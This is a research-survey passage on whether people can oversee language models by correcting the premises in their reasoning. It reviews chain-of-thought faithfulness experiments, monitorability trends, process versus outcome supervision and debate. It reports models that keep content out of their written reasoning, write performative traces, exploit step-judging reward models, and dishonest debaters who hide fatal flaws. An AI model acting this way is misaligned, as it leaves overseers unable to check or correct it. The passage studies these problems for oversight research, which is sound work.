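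Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran the experiment closest to a human correction. In each of their four tasks, a model fills in a structure, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from it. In the grading task, the model marks six to eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is a weighted sum of those marks. In the fact-checking task, the model's answers to a few yes-or-no questions determine the verdict on a claim. The third task uses a query to check a statement against a table, and the fourth uses a trace of a short program's variables to predict its output.

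The researchers replaced the structure with the right one if the model had filled it in wrongly, or planted an error if it was right, and then asked for the answer again. Exactly one answer followed from each edited structure. The table shows, for two of the 12 models, how often the answer followed from the model's own structure, and how often the answers followed from the structure both before and after the edit.

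| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, before and after | Qwen3 235B, before | Qwen3 235B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| Fact-checking | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Tables | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Program output | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

Averaged over all 12 models, the drop was 18 points for grading and 24 for both fact-checking and program output. It was only 7 points for tables, but the answers for tables had matched the structures just 29% of the time to begin with.

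The largest Qwen model ignored most edits to the program traces, probably because it could work out the output from the code. The smallest Qwen model, which was worse at working out the output, dropped by only 13 points. In grading, where the model needs the marked statements to calculate the score, the strongest models had some of the smallest drops. So a capable model may depend less on its displayed steps when it has another way to reach the answer.

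Planted errors changed right answers more reliably than corrections repaired wrong ones. This may be partly because the researchers could only correct structures that the model had got wrong, and those questions were probably harder. But people who correct a model also have to work with questions like these.

The researchers then had an outside program calculate the answer, so the model only had to pass the structure along. In most combinations of model and task, the drop fell below 3 points. Entailer similarly takes the final choice away from the model. However, a grading rubric has an exact rule for adding up the marks, while no such rule leads from "A penny is made of copper" to a conclusion about magnets, so Entailer has to rely on the model's own score for that step.

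Other remedies were less dependable. When the prompt described the edited structure as the most authoritative evidence, the share of cases in which Qwen3 8B was consistent before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edited structure raised its consistency in grading to 73%. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% but its consistency stayed at about 30%, which shows that a model can become much more accurate without becoming easier to correct. The researchers had switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

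### What a changed answer can establish

Editing a step is a fair test only if nothing else changes. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes changing a single claim, holding the other steps fixed, hiding the original answer from the editor, and deciding beforehand how the answer should change. In the penny example, the editor would change "A magnet can attract copper" to "A magnet cannot attract copper" and leave the premise about the penny unchanged. If the editor also rewrote the conclusion, the model could copy the new conclusion.

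Even a fair edit can make the reasoning look more important than it was. When a model continues from edited text, it reads a sentence that wasn't there when it produced its first answer. If the answer changes, that shows the model used the new sentence, but not that the old sentence produced the first answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to separate the effect of a written reasoning step from that of the network's internal activations at that step. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among invented words, with every fact in the prompt, and had it write down the result of each step. In one test, they replaced a written result with another word and let the model continue. The final answer changed to the one that followed from the new word in 88.2% of cases. In the other test, they left the text alone and replaced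 the activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had a different result. The model gave the answer that followed from that different result in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when they inserted the same activations at a random place.

The gap suggests that text edits overstate how much the model relied on its written steps. It was widest, at 20 points, for the easiest questions. Part of the gap may come from the method, because even replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, replacing activations succeeded on 68% of two-step questions but only 30% of six-step questions. Both models are small, and ordinary questions could give lower figures because lookups among nonsense words leave little room for shortcuts.

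An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have reached the same result from other premises. If the researchers planted a false statement, the model may have detected the error and rightly disregarded it. If they deleted a step, the model may have worked it out again. Only the first explanation, that the model ignored the step, would show that the step had no effect.

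Many experiments also leave out wrong answers, which are the ones people would want to correct. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step at a time and cuts off everything after it, but uses only questions that the model first answered correctly. This measures how easily an error makes a right answer wrong, and Somov and colleagues' results suggest that making a wrong answer right is harder.

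Whether changing a step affects the answer also depends on where the step comes in the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarizes work in which corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through. It also cites a comparison of 12 open models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how the models were trained than on their size.

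One likely reason late steps matter less is that the model has already settled on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open models. At each written step, they decoded the network's internal state to estimate whether it already favored the right answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the estimate barely moved while the model went on writing what looked like reasoning. Replacing the text of such steps changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring or random steps did more harm.

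A person who corrected one of those steps would probably be correcting commentary on an answer the model had already chosen. Reading more carefully might not help, because three AI judges that saw only the text put 82% of the cases they inspected in a different category. However, Li and colleagues tracked the probability of the right answer, so their method can't show when a model settled on a wrong one. They also found that written reasoning often improved accuracy, even on tasks where its timing matched the internal estimate poorly, so it would be a mistake to dismiss all of the text as decoration.

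### Premises that never appear

Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

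The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. Recent models were also better at keeping content out of their written reasoning when told to, though this was hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

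Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

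A model that can solve longer problems without writing may display fewer of the premises it uses, which leaves a person fewer to correct. If it can solve only six-minute problems without writing, it has to write down intermediate results to solve a longer one, and a person can correct any of them. If it can solve 40-minute problems that way, it could reach its answer first and write a short justification afterward. The tests show that GPT-6 Astra can work this way, but they don't measure how often it does so when it is free to write. When a premise isn't displayed, a user can still supply a missing fact, as TeachMe's users often did, but has to guess which fact the model lacks or has wrong.

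Training might instead strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This stage made the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. The result is encouraging, but reasoning can be informative about an answer without causing it. For example, reasoning that began by stating the answer would predict it perfectly but give a user no premise to correct.

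### Testing a correction on other answers

A person who can't inspect the cause can still test for it, because different causes produce different patterns of mistakes. If the chatbot's answer about the penny came from a belief about copper, the chatbot should also have been wrong about copper pans. If the answer came from an association between coins and magnets, the chatbot should have been right about copper pans but wrong about a Japanese one-yen coin, which is aluminum. The table shows the expected answers before and after the user denies that copper is magnetic, assuming the chatbot acts on the correction.

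| Does a magnet attract it? | Right answer | If the belief about copper was the cause | If the association with coins was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penny | No | Yes, then no | Yes, then probably no |
| A copper pan | No | Yes, then no | No, then no |
| A one-yen coin | No | No, then no | Yes, then yes |
| A steel pan | Yes | Yes, then yes | Yes, then yes |

The user can't distinguish the two causes by asking about the penny again, because the correction is likely to change that answer in either case. Asking about the one-yen coin can distinguish them, either before or after the correction. Asking about the copper pan can too, but only before the correction. Afterward, a right answer could mean that the correction worked or that the model had never been wrong about copper. The user can ask about the steel pan to check that the model hasn't become reluctant to call anything magnetic.

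The user should ask each question in a fresh conversation, with the stored correction available but without the discussion of the penny, so that the model can't copy its last answer. In TeachMe, the user can also check whether the new proof about the pan contains the corrected premise. This check is useful because about a quarter of the improved answers that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined had incoherent proofs.

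Even when a correction passes all these checks, the mistaken belief is still in the network. With its memory switched off, TeachMe would again answer that a magnet attracts a penny.

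## What does correcting premises offer an overseer that judging answers does not?

The usual alternative to correcting premises is answer judging, in which a person rates only the final answer. This works well when the person knows the answer or can test it. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not do or check unaided. On such tasks, a person who judges only the answer may be guessing.

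### The case for premises

A person may know the relevant facts without knowing the answer. Suppose a shop owner asks a model whether the shop has to register for a sales tax. The model says it does, because businesses with yearly sales above a certain limit must register and the shop's sales are above that limit. The owner knows no tax law and can't judge the answer, but knows last year's sales and can see that the second premise is false. The argument therefore fails, but the answer could still be right because another rule might require registration, so the owner should have the model try again.

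Dalvi Mishra and colleagues didn't test this advantage, because they designed TeachMe for teachers who already know the answers.

A correction also shows what to change. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a solution is correct, approving the answer conveys the same information as approving every step. If the solution is wrong, a verdict on the answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while a verdict on the steps also shows where. If a 20-step solution has one mistake, a verdict on the answer leaves all 20 steps to check. A correction like "A penny is made of copper" also supplies the replacement for the false premise.

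Correcting one premise can help with many questions, whereas marking an answer wrong applies only to that question. TeachMe's tests partly support this, mainly for added facts and for questions that shared a fact with the taught ones. But the human teachers spent about four and a half minutes per additional correct answer on the test questions, although the stored sentences could also help with other questions.

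Finally, checking premises can reveal that a right answer rests on a false premise, which an overseer who judged only the answer would miss. In an example from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a model was asked how many face masks a person uses every two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice each time. The model correctly worked out that the person uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and gave the right answer, 12.

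TeachMe's main experiment couldn't show this benefit either, because the simulated teacher skipped questions the system had answered correctly. As a result, nobody checked the proofs for roughly three-quarters of the teaching questions.

### The case for answers

Answers are quicker to judge than the steps behind them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Labelling the steps takes 12 judgments from a legal expert or a trained model, while labelling the verdict takes one.

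Some answers can also be tested directly. Anyone with a magnet and a penny can settle the question about the penny without knowing what either is made of. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. They suggest judging outcomes when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and judging the process otherwise. Completeness is hard to achieve, since a program can pass all its tests and still delete a file that no test checks.

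The result of testing an answer also doesn't depend on how the model presents its reasoning. Explanations made people in Kim and colleagues' experiment more likely to accept wrong answers, and the premises a model displays may have had little to do with its answer. Someone who tests the answer by holding a magnet to the coin avoids both problems. A person who has no test, and judges an answer by how plausible it sounds, has much less protection from them.

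### How mistakes add up across premises

Suppose a checker judges each premise correctly 90% of the time, and that the mistakes are independent. A sound proof passes only if the checker judges all its premises correctly:

chance that a sound proof passes = 0.9ⁿ

Here n is the number of premises. The checker wrongly challenges a sound proof 41% of the time when the proof has five premises and 88% of the time when it has 20.

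If one of five premises is false, these are the possible results:

| Premises the checker flags | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the false one | 59% |
| The false one and at least one true one | 31% |
| None | 7% |
| Only true ones | 3% |

The checker flags the false premise 90% of the time, but in about a third of those cases it also flags something true. If the system stored every objection, it would often store a new error along with the correction.

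To compare this with answer judging, suppose the checker rejects an answer whenever any premise looks false. Suppose also that every wrong answer comes from a proof with exactly one false premise, and every right answer from a sound proof. The table shows how often the checker would judge the answer correctly.

| Length of proof | Half of the answers are right | 80% of the answers are right |
|---|---|---|
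| Five premises | 76% | 66% |
| Twenty premises | 55% | 29% |

A person who judges the answer directly with 80% accuracy does better than the premise checker in all four cases. A person who accepts every answer without reading it also does better in the right-hand column. To let 90% of sound proofs through, the checker would need to judge each premise correctly about 98% of the time for a proof with five premises, and 99.5% of the time for one with twenty.

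Checking premises is much more useful when the person already knows that the answer is wrong. Suppose the checker then has to name one of the five premises, and picks at random from the flagged ones, or from all five if none is flagged. This finds the false premise 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. So if there is a good test of the answer, it makes sense to use it first and check the premises only when the answer fails. TeachMe works in this order. But this leaves false premises uncorrected when the answer is right, and it doesn't help the shop owner, who can't test the answer.

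The assumption of independence probably overstates the rate of false challenges. A person who knows little about metals is likely to misjudge several premises about metals in the same proof. If the checker always misjudged either all of a proof's premises or none of them, they would wrongly challenge only 10% of sound proofs, whatever their length. People can also choose to challenge only the premises they are sure are false, which reduces false challenges but lets more false premises through.

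Checking fewer steps also limits false challenges. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a compromise for training data in which the learner receives a label for every k-th step. A checker who judged every fifth step of a 20-step argument would make four judgments and wrongly challenge a sound argument 34% of the time instead of 88%, but would leave 16 steps unchecked.

Automated checkers have a similar problem with length. Lightman and colleagues and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) both score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, much as Entailer does with premises. A solution with 20 steps that each score 0.95 gets only 0.36, even if every step is correct.

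Detail affects some AI overseers much more than others. *Beyond Accuracy* tested five models as checkers of restaurant recommendations. As the accompanying account of the procedure became more detailed, the most affected model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two frontier models from Anthropic barely changed. The effect depended on claims of having verified things as well as on length, so the experiment doesn't directly test the arithmetic above. But it suggests that a good checker can read a longer account without becoming much more suspicious.

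### People checking work they didn't do

In the arithmetic study by Zhou and colleagues, students located most of the planted errors, but they could have solved the problems themselves. Scalable oversight is concerned with problems the overseer can't solve alone, and two other studies come closer to that situation.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that finds information on the web. In one experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company saw three kinds of summary and judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited text explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, which of those requirements the agent had met, and what assumptions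 the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who missed an error often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This is a reason for caution about showing people reasoning, but the table doesn't show that judging answers alone works better, because the specification included the premises behind the answer, such as the assumption that a family buying museum memberships wouldn't bring guests. The format that did badly was a narrative of the agent's actions, which gave people a sensible-looking sequence and few specific claims to dispute.

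The samples are also small. Each figure for wrong answers rests on 23 judgments, so the flowchart and the specification differ by six judgments. Each type of summary had its own three questions, and the specification's may have been easier.

The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions, with easier access to the details, and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the agent's original display, but their accuracy was about the same. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

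In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on questions that required specialist knowledge. Participants knew that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. In the experiment closest to premise checking, everyone read a long answer and could research it online. One group also received structured guidance from the model on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong.

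Their other experiment tested a different remedy by having half of its 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This helped when the model was wrong but produced no overall gain. A method that makes people more critical can hurt as much when the model is right as it helps when the model is wrong, much as in the numerical example.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They found that part of this success probably came from people knowing things the model didn't. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. A participant could have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model.

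Even if an overseer can know the facts without knowing the answer, people will know fewer general facts that models lack as models improve. The shop owner's advantage should last longer, because the shop's sales figures are private. Premise checking may therefore remain most useful for facts about a person's own circumstances and least useful for textbook facts like those TeachMe's users supplied.

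The two studies show that making a model's reasoning available to people, or guiding them through its claims, doesn't reliably improve their judgment. But neither study randomly assigned people to judge either premises or answers on the same questions, so they don't establish whether people would do better if they had to mark each premise true or false.

### Training on steps and training on answers

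Researchers have compared the two kinds of feedback more directly when training models. Training on feedback about individual steps is often called process supervision, and training on feedback about final answers is called outcome supervision. Researchers often use the feedback first to train a reward model to score solutions. They can then use the scores to choose among solutions or to train another model.

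Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison, using school arithmetic problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often the reasoning behind right answers contained a mistake.

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
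| Rewarded for right answers, then filtered by an answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions, then filtered by an answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions, then trained and filtered with a step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Feedback on answers alone produced nearly as many right answers and required far less labelling. But many more of those right answers had faulty reasoning, which judging answers can't catch. The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise. They come from 200 problems per model, and the 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, or 22.8% if it counted when either did.

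Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on whether answers were right agreed more often with human judgments of the steps (85%) than with labels of the kind it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. When they used this reward model for training, instead of rewarding right answers directly, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

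Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that judging steps had a clearer advantage over judging answers on harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions and trained a reward model on them. The reward model then chose the best of many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution for 72.9%. A reward model trained on answers did so for 63.8%, and picking the most common answer was correct for 61.3%.

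The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They gave each one the same solutions and varied only the labels, which came from the large step-trained model instead of from people. Step labels produced better results at every amount of data. The researchers suggest that this is because an answer-trained model has to infer where a wrong solution went wrong. On hard problems, where most solutions contain a mistake, a label marking another one wrong adds little information. They attribute the smaller differences in the DeepMind study to its having fewer step labels.

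Neither study shows that people can judge steps without knowing the answer. OpenAI's labelers saw the correct final answer, and DeepMind's saw a full reference solution. Even so, OpenAI accepted only labelers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of trial problems.

More recent work tries to check individual steps without paying people to label them. One common method has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that this takes a lot of computation and that the resulting score can fail to reflect whether the step is correct. For example, a model that continued from the sentence about "2 days in a day" might well reach 12 every time, despite the error.

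Their own method, TIPS, has a model reason about a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer is right. Only that last prediction earns a reward, but checking the steps carefully improves the prediction, so the training also strengthens the checking. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions, performed strongly on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in reasoning. This builds on DeepMind's finding that answer labels can teach a model to judge steps. It also makes the choice between the two kinds of feedback less stark than it seemed in 2023. But TIPS needs to know which answers are right, so it doesn't solve the problem of questions whose answers nobody can judge.

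A model trained to judge reasoning steps can also be fooled. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such a judge's scores can exploit its quirks to score higher without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar point and proposes checking steps with a program where possible. That suits steps whose output must have a particular form, but it would not catch a false premise that is well formed, such as "A penny is made of magnetic metal".

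Most of this research concerns formal reasoning, such as mathematics, where a checker can judge by logic whether a step follows. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends it to systems that look up documents, where a checker must also judge whether the documents support the step. TeachMe's premises are harder to check because the model usually produces them from memory, without a document to check them against.

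### Why a step label is not a correction

These results are encouraging for step-level oversight, but they don't show that storing corrections works. A step label is a score, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of training discards the content of the annotator's judgment. An annotator who rejects "A magnet can attract copper" may know that copper isn't magnetic, but the training data records only that the step was wrong.

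The label then becomes one of hundreds of thousands used to adjust a model's weights. The model learns to prefer good steps in general, which can help with problems that share no facts with the training examples. TeachMe's memory can't do that, since a stored sentence about copper helps only with questions that involve copper. But a user can delete a stored sentence, which isn't possible with a single label once the model has been trained on it.

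If training rewards a model for steps that people approve of, the model may learn to write steps that look acceptable, whether or not they are true. Storing a correction in TeachMe doesn't create this incentive, because the model's weights stay fixed. Developers would create it if they later trained a model to avoid being corrected.

The methods could work together. A model trained on step labels might state its premises more clearly and make fewer careless mistakes, leaving people with fewer premises to correct. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues suggest eventually retraining the model on the corrections it has accumulated.

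### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Premise checking assumes that somebody can find the false premise. The hardest objection to it is that a model could give a long argument that everyone knows is wrong but in which nobody can find the mistake.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in tests of debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides between them. The debaters break an argument into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat the process until they reach a claim the judge can assess. Barnes and Christiano used people in place of the AI systems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate.

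They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A fast mathematical test shows that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has no prime factors. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these premises is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which premise was false could use that ability to find the factors, which nobody knew how to do.

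In this example, an overseer can easily judge the answer but would find it practically impossible to correct the premise. Searching downward from the false conclusion, as in algorithmic debugging, doesn't help, because the first step is to decide which of the two premises is false.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this particular form. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. They could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. In their recipe, the debater chooses a claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. After ten such claims for a wrong answer, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand if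 they are independent. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

Length and complexity are not enough to identify these arguments, because honest arguments can be long and complex too. Barnes and Christiano give two partial examples of honest arguments. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly. If each of 30 claims had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there would be a 26% chance of at least one error. An honest debater and a dishonest one could both truthfully tell the judge that any particular claim is probably correct.

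Experts often don't reach conclusions by the route they would use to explain them. A physicist may see the answer to a problem at once, from experience with similar ones, but need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap for AI systems. A computation that is short for the AI can become too long for it to write out in full when broken into steps that a person can judge.

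### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into a few claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and a person judges the last one. The prover's reward in that final round is:

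reward = s × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability that the claim is true, and v is 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if not. The value of s is 1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right.

In a simplified one-round debate, the prover's argument has ten claims. One is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives every claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimator gives the same probabilities, the prover gains 0.1 every time. The prover's average gain therefore differs between the two cases, without anyone having to identify the false claim.

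In longer debates, the prover also earns rewards in earlier rounds by predicting where the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its old ones. The possible rewards grow each round, so an estimator that misstates its probabilities early loses more when the inconsistency is revealed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if certain conditions hold. They also prove that an honest estimator, using computing effort comparable to the prover's, can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low even if the prover hides its flaw.

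The main condition for the first guarantee is stability, which means that small doubts about the individual claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

An argument with a small ρ is stable. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies are favorable, ρ is 4, no matter how many studies there are, because it takes many errors to overturn the majority.

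An entailment proof is much less stable because it needs all its premises. With five premises, the conclusion can fail five times as often as any one of them, so ρ is 5. With ten, ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of at least 1 ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument d levels deep. At three levels, this minimum is 1/625 for five premises per step and 1/10,000 for ten. Rewards that small would be hard to learn from. The estimator's work can also grow steeply with the number of claims in each round. One factor in the theorem's bound is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten.

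The prover must also be able to answer every claim that comes up correctly, which excludes the physicist who is sure of the conclusion but unsure of some steps in the written justification. The person at the end has to judge correctly, and the researchers list systematic human errors as an open problem. The guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so they don't ensure a correct verdict on any one of them. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires knowing the right answers. In practice, training would have to find the estimator, and the paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether it does.

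A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in how the original paper defined stability. Stability is needed only for accepting true arguments. Under the rules, an unstable argument is rejected whether it is true or false. The difficulty that Barnes and Christiano found therefore remains, but it is safer because the risk is rejecting sound arguments instead of accepting unsound ones.

This is only a partial answer for someone who wants to correct a model. If a conclusion depends on ten premises that each have a 90% chance of being true, an overseer has good reason not to rely on it. But the overseer still doesn't know which premise is false, so they have no correction to store and use on the next question.
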